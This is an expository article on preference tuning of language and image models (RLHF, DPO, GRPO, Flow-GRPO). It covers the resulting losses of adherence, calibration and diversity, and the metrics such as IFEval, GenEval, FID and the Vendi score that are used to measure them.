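# Tradeoffs between instruction adherence and output quality after preference tuning: how they are measured and whether they are fundamental

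## What is preference tuning, and what can it cost?

Preference tuning is further training of a text or image model on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. The model can train on these judgements directly, or a second network can learn to predict them and then score new outputs. The method became well known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers of image generators use it too. It usually raises the score used in training, but other properties of the outputs may get worse. An image model may produce nearly the same picture again and again, and a language model may give wrong answers with very high confidence. Researchers have not settled whether such losses are inherent to the method or result from the way developers currently apply it.

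### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model can follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The continuation is plausible text, but it doesn't help the person asking. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards a model for capturing the statistics of language, while the user wants a task done. For many tasks (the paper's example is being funny), nobody can write the user's aim as a formula.

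Supervised fine-tuning deals with part of this. People, or now often other models, write good responses to many instructions, and the network trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. The model now answers the sleep question with advice to keep regular hours, avoid caffeine late in the day, and keep the bedroom dark and quiet. But it has only learned to imitate examples, and its training hasn't shown it which of two decent replies people would prefer.

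Preference tuning supplies that information. A labeller might see the short reply next to a longer one, with steps for tonight, habits for the week and a line about when to see a doctor, and choose the longer one. After training on many thousands of such choices, the model leans towards the kind of reply labellers prefer. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He also points out that it works on whole responses and shows the model what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy examples token by token.

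*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that made the method standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the result to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion, which largely explains why developers accept side effects.

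Lambert reports that by 2026 leading assistants go through many rounds of post-training (all training after pretraining), and that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, takes a growing share of the computation. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages.

### The training objective

A reward model reads a prompt and an output and returns a score. It normally learns from comparisons between outputs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people will choose one output over the other. If the scores are equal, people will choose each output half the time. If one score is higher by one, they will choose that output about 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because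 the formula uses only the difference.

With a reward model in hand, the standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an output that the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, produces for it, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over prompts and outputs. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the supervised fine-tuned model where tuning starts. The KL divergence measures how much the tuned model differs from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid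 x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the tuned model's own outputs, and it is zero when both models give every output the same probability.

The coefficient β scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the tuned model has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give a certain reply to the sleep question. The penalty then subtracts β times the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3β, from that reply's reward. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, this is less than 0.05, which is small compared with a reward gap of one. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers rated models poorly when β was 0 or 2, and highest when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

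Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, so a model whose outputs are very different can get high scores for bad work. Second, the penalty preserves variety. The reward term scores one output at a time, so if one reply to the sleep question scores slightly above all others, the model would maximise that term alone by giving that reply every time. Only the KL term penalises losing the reference model's spread of alternatives.

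### Two ways to pursue it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution, a reweighted version of the reference model, and run the algebra backwards: whatever the reward function, one can write it as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that compares a preferred output $y_w$ with a rejected one $y_l$ and contains nothing but the two language models:

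$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The function σ turns a gap into a probability. Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate. Because the pairs already exist, the model doesn't need to generate anything during training, so DPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning and is much simpler to run.

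In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs as it trains, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm behind InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each score with a prediction from a value model, an extra network typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four replies to the sleep question with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 would get values of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the best reply and lowers it for every token in the worst. GRPO also limits how far one update can go and includes a KL penalty in the loss. The experiments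 in *DeepSeekMath* were on mathematics and sampled 64 outputs per question. GRPO counts as preference tuning when the scores come from a model of human preferences, but it can also use scores from a program that checks answers.

### Image models

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. A flow model instead learns which direction to move in at each point between noise and image, and follows that direction in steps. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) covers three ways of tuning diffusion models to preferences, and all three have a counterpart for flow models.

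Methods that tune diffusion models from comparisons adapt DPO, which needs the probability of an output. That probability is hard to compute for a finished image because countless noisy paths lead to it. Diffusion-DPO, the best-known adaptation, replaces the loss over whole paths with an upper bound on it, then uses ordinary denoising errors in place of the probabilities, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The trainer adds noise to a preferred and a rejected image, and both the tuned model and the reference model try to predict that noise. In the version that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes, the loss falls when the tuned model improves on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

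Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, treat each denoising step as an action and the score of the finished image as the reward. They work with any score, including one from a program that counts the objects in the picture. Backpropagation through the reward is more direct. If the reward model is a neural network, the trainer can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, then propagate that calculation back through the denoising steps to adjust the image model's weights. This requires a differentiable reward, one that responds smoothly to small changes, so it doesn't work with a human click or a count of objects.

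### Four properties that tuning can change

Adherence is how closely an output follows the prompt. Papers on image models also call it consistency or alignment. If someone asks for sleep advice in three sentences and gets a page of text with headings, adherence is poor even if the advice is good. An image model fails on adherence if the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere and the model produces a blue cube on a red sphere.

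Fidelity is how realistic and free of defects the output is, whatever the prompt was. A flawless photograph of a cat has high fidelity but no adherence if the prompt asked for a dog. A hand with six fingers is a fidelity failure. In text, a comparable defect would be a reply that repeats a paragraph or breaks off halfway.

Diversity is how much outputs differ, either across repeated samples for one prompt or across different prompts. Diversity is low in the first sense when twenty requests for a bedtime story yield twenty stories about the same lost rabbit, or when twenty portraits of "a doctor" have almost the same face. It is low in the second sense when a model answers questions about sleep, tax and poetry in the same format.

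A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated assistant is right 80% of the time on answers it gives with 80% confidence (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). A model's confidence may appear in its wording or in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Calibration here applies only to language models, because image generators do not normally attach a confidence to a picture.

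A labeller comparing two outputs can see whether each one follows the prompt and is well made. But assessing diversity requires many samples, and assessing calibration requires many answers that someone has checked for correctness. Pairwise comparisons carry very little information about either property, so we have no particular reason to expect training on them to preserve diversity or calibration.

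### The alignment tax

Such losses are usually called an *alignment tax*, a term older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that sense, the tax is the capability a developer gives up to have an AI system that reliably tries to do what people want. By December 2021, Askell and colleagues had measured such a tax by putting a long prompt of example conversations in front of language models of various sizes. The prompt reduced the abilities of small models and left large ones about as capable as before.

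InstructGPT applied the phrase "alignment tax" to preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on standard language benchmarks and found that reinforcement learning had lowered their scores on several. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Higher scores are better throughout.

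| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of their remedy, which was to train the model on text from GPT-3's original pretraining data alongside each reinforcement learning update, with eight pretraining examples for every training episode. This doubled the training time, recovered most of the losses on these tests and barely affected labellers' preferences. They also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but even with β at 100 times its default, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to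 outputs for the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and looked little like a reading test.

Supervised training on human demonstrations, rather than reinforcement learning, could account for most of the decline in DROP scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1. Adding pretraining data to the PPO training raised the score only to 15.2. But InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in customers' tasks that required using only information from a supplied text, where it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

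The phrase has since been used for more than lower benchmark scores. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the tax includes lost calibration and lost diversity, and that measuring accuracy alone can miss these losses. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.48. *EpiCaR* (2026) calls this wider sense of the tax "Calibration Cost". However, Hu and colleagues compared base models with officially released ones, and they use "instruction tuning" for any alignment-related post-training. Their figures therefore show that something after pretraining damaged calibration, but not how much of the damage came from preference tuning.

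## How are adherence, fidelity and diversity measured?

The most direct way to find out whether an output follows its prompt and looks right is to ask people. But that is slow and expensive, and a team comparing many training runs may have more than a hundred thousand outputs to score. Most evidence about the costs of preference tuning therefore comes from automatic metrics. Each metric stands in for a human judgement, and each goes wrong in particular conditions, some of which preference tuning itself tends to create. (Calibration has its own measure, expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy.)

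### Adherence

For language models, the easiest instructions to check are those a short program can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses 25 types of such instruction, including minimum word counts, required keywords and a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level.

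A simple check can fail a correct answer. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with a certain phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score. The program tries eight versions of each response, with and without its formatting marks, first line and last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score can also accept an incorrect response, such as one that exceeds its word limit until the program deletes a line.

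IFEval also doesn't measure the quality of an answer. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words, so a short answer passes even if it names the wrong person. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, points out that a response can meet its word count and include its keywords while being incoherent or in the wrong language. It uses a version of the test that fails such responses. Developers can also train a model to pass IFEval's checks. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that received a reward of 1 in training when a response passed all of IFEval's strict checks and 0 otherwise. A high score from such a model is weak evidence that it follows instructions no program can check, such as a request for a light tone.

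*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) applies the same approach to images. Its 553 prompts come from templates that ask for certain objects, sometimes with a number, a colour or a position. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises in the image, and software counts the boxes and compares the positions of their centres. To check a colour, the software cuts out the object, paints the background grey and passes the result to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. An image counts as correct only if everything the prompt asked for is right.

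In a study of 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Some of its mistakes had clear causes: background showing through a hole in an object can cause errors in the colour check, overlapping objects of the same type can merge into one box, and clip art looks different from the photographs used to train the detector.

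Better image models have made these errors more serious. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models released over about three years. The table gives results for six of these models, in per cent.

| Image model | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
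| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

People rated Gemini's images the most accurate, but GenEval ranked Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on this benchmark, so an error of almost 18 points can easily hide a real improvement or produce a false one. In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image composition, GenEval marked 227 of the method's images as failures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of those satisfied the prompt. Preference tuning often changes the style of a model's images, so a lower GenEval score after tuning could come from detector errors rather than worse adherence.

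Newer metrics mostly rely on models that answer questions about images. For the Davidsonian Scene Graph score (DSG), a language model turns the prompt into simple questions, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) uses DSG because earlier work found such methods easier to interpret than similarity scores.

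Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere and the model draws a blue cube on a red sphere. Three of the five answers match, because the picture contains a cube and a sphere and the cube is on the sphere. Only the two answers about colour don't match, so the image scores 0.6 even though the colours are swapped. Errors by either model also affect the score. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples where TIFA, an earlier method of the same type, gave inaccurate scores, and where a scorer trained on human ratings had trouble with counting and negation.

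VQAScore instead puts the whole prompt into one question. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced the method, found that it matched human ratings better than the alternatives tested. Kamath and colleagues got slightly better results by asking about each element and combining the model's confidence in the answers. With their method, a randomly chosen correct image outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. They also released 800 harder prompts with up to ten elements each. Human raters judged that the best of the eight models got 35.8% of a sample of these prompts entirely right.

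Benchmark scores also vary by chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the random error in the score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one image model and 2.4 for another. Using four images per prompt halves both figures. The paper also scores some images with a second, independent judge model to guard against gains that depend on one judge's mistakes.

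CLIPScore is older and needs much less computation. CLIP converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for a closer match. A single score for the whole image carries little information about how many objects there are or which object has which colour. Ghosh and colleagues tested CLIPScore with the best available version of CLIP and the best pass mark for each task. It agreed with people 80% of the time overall and did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but it was 22 points worse on counting.

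### Fidelity

The best-known measure of fidelity, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a reference set, usually real photographs. An image classifier called Inception converts each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. For each set, the trainer then calculates the mean of the features, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, a matrix that records how much they vary and how they vary together. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the formula as

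$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

FID mixes fidelity with diversity. For a single feature, such as brightness, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator whose pictures are as varied as the photographs but too bright on average might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that produces the same average picture every time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0. Both have an FID of 1, although the first has lost fidelity and the second has lost all its diversity. FID also doesn't depend on the prompts, so shuffling the pictures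 among them would leave it unchanged.

Astolfi and colleagues instead use precision, to keep the two properties separate. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy. To map that region, researchers draw a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach its *k*th nearest neighbour among the other real images. A generated image counts as realistic if it lands inside any sphere. A generator can therefore get a perfect score by repeating one realistic image. An unusual real image also has distant neighbours, so its sphere is large and may include some poor generated images. When real images of the same prompt are available, Astolfi and colleagues also find the real image most similar to each generated one and average those similarities.

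Learned preference scores are the third common measure. For images, they come from reward models such as HPS (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward. As Ghosh and colleagues note, these scores combine realism, attractiveness and adherence in one number, so readers can't tell from a higher score which of them improved. The scores are also popular as training rewards; Jena and colleagues, for example, tuned image models on PickScore and the second version of HPS. If a model's PickScore rises after training on PickScore, the optimisation has worked, but checking whether the images are better requires human judgement or a different metric.

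These scores can rise while pictures get worse, even without any training. Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance. At each step, they predict the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference by a factor called the guidance scale. A larger scale makes the image match the prompt more closely, but too large a scale produces garish colours and visible defects. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives the example of an astronaut riding a horse. As the scale went from 5.5 to 20, the HPS v2 score rose from 31.5 to 32.6, although the image was deteriorating by the end. ImageReward and CLIPScore also rose with the scale, while PickScore did not rise throughout this range. The paper explains this by saying that people tend to choose vivid pictures, so the networks learned to score them highly.

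*Guidance Matters* also proposes a control. It calculates how much of a new guidance method's effect amounts to a larger guidance scale, then compares the method with ordinary guidance at that scale. In this comparison, the apparent advantage of the eight methods tested shrank or disappeared. One of the eight was a decoy the researchers designed to raise preference scores without improving the images. The same test could compare a preference-tuned model with its base model at a higher guidance scale.

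### Diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so researchers must choose which outputs to group before they choose a formula. Astolfi and colleagues measured variety within prompts by generating ten images for each of 5,000 prompts, scoring each group of ten and averaging the scores. For variety across prompts, they generated one image for each of 30,000 prompts and scored the whole collection. The two results can be very different. A model that always generates the same image for a given prompt has no variety within prompts, but its collection may look varied because the prompts differ. A model that tends to add a sunset to everything could vary the composition within each prompt and still produce a collection that looks alike. To detect such tendencies, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a judge model to answer four yes-or-no questions about each image's style,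 regardless of the prompt.

Recall reverses the roles used in precision. Researchers draw the spheres around the generated images and count the share of real images that fall inside. If a model never draws old doctors, real photographs of old doctors will fall outside the spheres and lower its recall. But a few strange outputs can raise recall, because their neighbours are distant and their spheres are therefore large.

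Mean pairwise embedding distance doesn't need a reference set. For $K$ outputs, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, define it as

$$D=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the embeddings of outputs $i$ and $j$, and $P=K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Identical outputs score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. The method works for text or images, given a suitable embedding network, but the score depends on which differences that network represents. Nonsense outputs can also raise the score, so some studies measure diversity only among good outputs.

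Distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and the simplest version of the metric divides the number of different n-grams by the total. "The lost rabbit found the lost moon" has six two-word runs, five of them different, so it scores 0.83. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance and score lower. To correct for this, Karouzos and colleagues use a length-adjusted version, EAD:

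$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

$U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is the total number and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items expected from $T$ random draws out of $V$. The final score is the average of the results for n from 1 to 5.

Even when diversity is measured by counting different words, the result can depend on how much text the researcher counts. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine rounds. Within windows of 100 words, the share of different words rose from 75% to 84%, but the total vocabulary fell by 43% in texts of equal length. The model was repeating common words less often while losing rare ones. The study used self-training rather than preference tuning, but the two measures could disagree wherever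 training changes how often a model uses common and rare words.

The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different outputs a set contains. Put the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs in a $K\times K$ table, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by $K$. The eigenvalues of this matrix, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$, add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

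$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

For four identical bedtime stories, every matrix entry is 1/4, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. For four unrelated stories, all four eigenvalues are 1/4 and the score is 4. For two pairs of duplicates, two eigenvalues are 1/2 and the score is 2. The table adds two less obvious cases and the mean pairwise distance for each set.

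| Four outputs | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All different, every pair with similarity 0.5 | 0.625, and 0.125 three times | 2.93 | 0.5 |
| All unrelated | 0.25 four times | 4 | 1 |

Three identical stories and one outlier can have the same mean pairwise distance as four stories that all differ moderately, but their Vendi score is much lower. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of samples, so scores from 4 outputs aren't comparable with scores from 16. Researchers usually calculate mean distance and the Vendi score from the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues did, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

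### Real data or the base model?

FID and recall need a comparison set, and the choice of set can change how a tuned model scores. Suppose developers tune a model to produce paintings instead of photographs, and it still depicts as many different scenes as before. Compared with real photographs, its output will appear to have lost coverage. Comparing a tuned model with its untuned version tests the effect of tuning more directly. Jena and colleagues did this by giving both models the same 40 prompts and the same random seeds, with 50 images per prompt. But this method treats the untuned model's output as perfect, so if that model sometimes draws hands with six fingers, a tuned model that stops doing so is counted as moving away from the standard.

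A change of style still counts against the tuned model in this comparison, because FID and recall both depend on where the images lie in feature space. Jena and colleagues therefore proposed the spectral distance, which compares only how widely each set spreads. They calculate the covariance of the features for each set, take the eigenvalues (the amounts of variation along its main directions), line them up from largest to smallest and add the squared differences:

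$$\mathrm{SCD}=\sum_i\big(\lambda^{(i)}_1-\lambda^{(i)}_2\big)^2$$

The formula uses neither the means nor the directions in which the images vary. In the one-feature example, the only eigenvalue is the variance. The generator with over-bright but varied pictures has a variance of 1, like the photographs, so its spectral distance is 0. The generator that repeats one picture has a variance of 0 and a distance of 1, although FID gave both generators the same score. Jena and colleagues illustrate a case where the two metrics rank sets of images in opposite order. A narrow set centred near the original scores better on FID, while a set whose centre has shifted but which kept its full spread scores better on spectral distance.

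The spectral distance could be zero even if a model stopped varying people's faces and varied the background by the same amount instead. The distance also grows when a set becomes more varied, so a large value alone doesn't show that diversity has fallen.

### Wording, meaning and method

Post-training can make outputs more varied by one measure and less varied by another. Karouzos and colleagues found this in Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers also published versions from each stage of training. They compared the base model with the finished Think model, which reasons in writing before it answers, by sampling 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from the WritingPrompts dataset. They scored only the stories, not the reasoning. Length-adjusted distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who had only the n-gram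 figures would conclude that post-training had made the stories far more diverse.

Like the embedding distance, the Vendi score fell, from 6.9 effectively different stories to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the finished model uses varied wording for much the same content. But they also ran a classifier that detects contradictions between passages, and by that measure the finished model's stories still made inconsistent claims. So the stories probably differ in events while sharing themes, tone or structure. Part of the rise in n-gram diversity may reflect less repetition, because base models can get stuck repeating phrases at the fairly low sampling temperature used here.

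Embedding distance can also be misleading. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined mathematics, where the wording of correct solutions can vary independently of the method. Annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether the solutions in each of 80 correct pairs used the same approach. Both n-gram distance and embedding distance often did not match their judgments. Real differences in method are hidden by the text that solutions to the same problem share, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. Rewording has the opposite effect. After small changes such as rewriting *y = mx + b* as *mx − y + b = 0*, pairs with the same approach tended to end up further apart than pairs with different approaches.

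To count approaches on a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, while annotators agreed with each other on 80%. They then trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using correctness rather than human preferences as the reward. The average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Adding a reward for varied text kept the text varied, but the average number of approaches fell further, to 1.52. About 80% of the gain in textual variety late in that training came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

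Rewarding the number of approaches directly didn't help either. Lee and colleagues used a smaller judge model to group the solutions during training and gave higher rewards to solutions in smaller groups. The number of approaches fell by 18% as counted by that judge, and by 38% as counted by GPT-5.2, which wasn't used in training.

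## What does preference tuning cost image models?

Developers tune image models on two main types of reward: preference scores such as HPS or PickScore, and adherence tests such as GenEval. Training on either usually raises that score a lot, but it has made the images less varied. Preference training has also made some strong models follow prompts less accurately, and adherence training can badly damage image quality unless a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

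Most of the measurements concern two training methods, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025), which both apply GRPO to flow models. A flow model normally follows one fixed path from its starting noise to the finished image. Reinforcement learning needs random choices that it can make more or less likely, so both methods add a little noise at each step.

### Training on a preference score

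*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used both methods to tune FLUX.1-dev, a widely used flow model. One pair of runs used HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, and another combined it with CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the prompt. Each run lasted 300 steps. The last four columns come from DivGenBench, a diversity benchmark that the same team built. Higher scores are better except for face similarity, where a lower score means more varied faces.

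| Method and reward | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout spread | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
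| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

With HPS as the only reward, Flow-GRPO lowered the model's GenEval score by almost 15 points and reduced its style coverage by three quarters and its photographic variance by more than half. DanceGRPO caused a similar drop in GenEval but smaller losses of variety. Detector errors might explain part of the drop in GenEval, but CLIP's score for the match between image and prompt also fell, from 0.315 to 0.283 with Flow-GRPO and 0.293 with DanceGRPO. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the tuned models also failed to draw well-known characters such as Iron Man.

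Adding CLIP to the reward cut the gain in HPS by about half, but Flow-GRPO recovered most of the lost GenEval score and DanceGRPO recovered some of it. Faces became about as varied as the untuned model's, or slightly more so. Style coverage stayed well below its original level, and with DanceGRPO it was lower with CLIP than without. Rewarding prompt match therefore preserves adherence better than variety.

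DanceGRPO had reported a similar drop in adherence. Training FLUX on HPS alone lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561, but adding CLIP as a second reward raised it to 0.687, above the untuned model's score. Chen and colleagues got only 0.581 with the same two rewards, although they used DanceGRPO's published settings. The size of the drop evidently depends on details of the training run, and a method may also do worse when tested by a team proposing a rival method.

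Preference training can improve adherence in a weaker model. In *DanceGRPO*, training Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, on HPS alone raised its GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521 and also raised its CLIP score. Adherence counts towards HPS, so a model that often leaves out objects can raise its score by including them. FLUX made fewer such mistakes before training, so more of its gains probably had to come from style.

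### What DivGenBench measures

DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions. Every prompt states the attribute under test.

| Dimension | What the prompts ask for | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Portraits of people with a given age, ethnicity, gender and facial feature | Average similarity between the faces, according to a face-recognition network |
| Style | A scene in one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo | How much of a collection of real paintings the images resemble |
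| Layout | Two to five objects of the same kind | How little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt |
| Tone | A scene with a given brightness, contrast or saturation | How widely these three properties vary, as a sum of standard deviations |

The style score measures how much of a large collection of paintings from the WikiArt website a model's images cover, relative to real paintings. Software finds the most similar painting in the collection for each generated image, counts how many different paintings come up, and estimates how many would come up with unlimited images. The score is that estimate divided by the same figure for a separate set of real paintings. Untuned FLUX scored 18%, which fell to 4% after Flow-GRPO training on HPS.

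Only the layout score compares repeated images for one prompt. The others compare images from prompts that describe different things, so they mix diversity with adherence. A model that draws the same dark picture for every prompt about a dimly lit room and the same bright picture for every prompt about a sunny room would get a good tone score because it follows both kinds of prompt. A model that makes every room sunny would get a poor score, even if it drew a different room each time. The tone score also doesn't depend on which picture is dark, so a model that chose brightness at random could score well.

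Chen and colleagues also propose a competing training method that corrects the reward for its bias. Their method gets the best result on all four dimensions and beats even untuned FLUX. The team chose the prompts and formulas used to judge its own method, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

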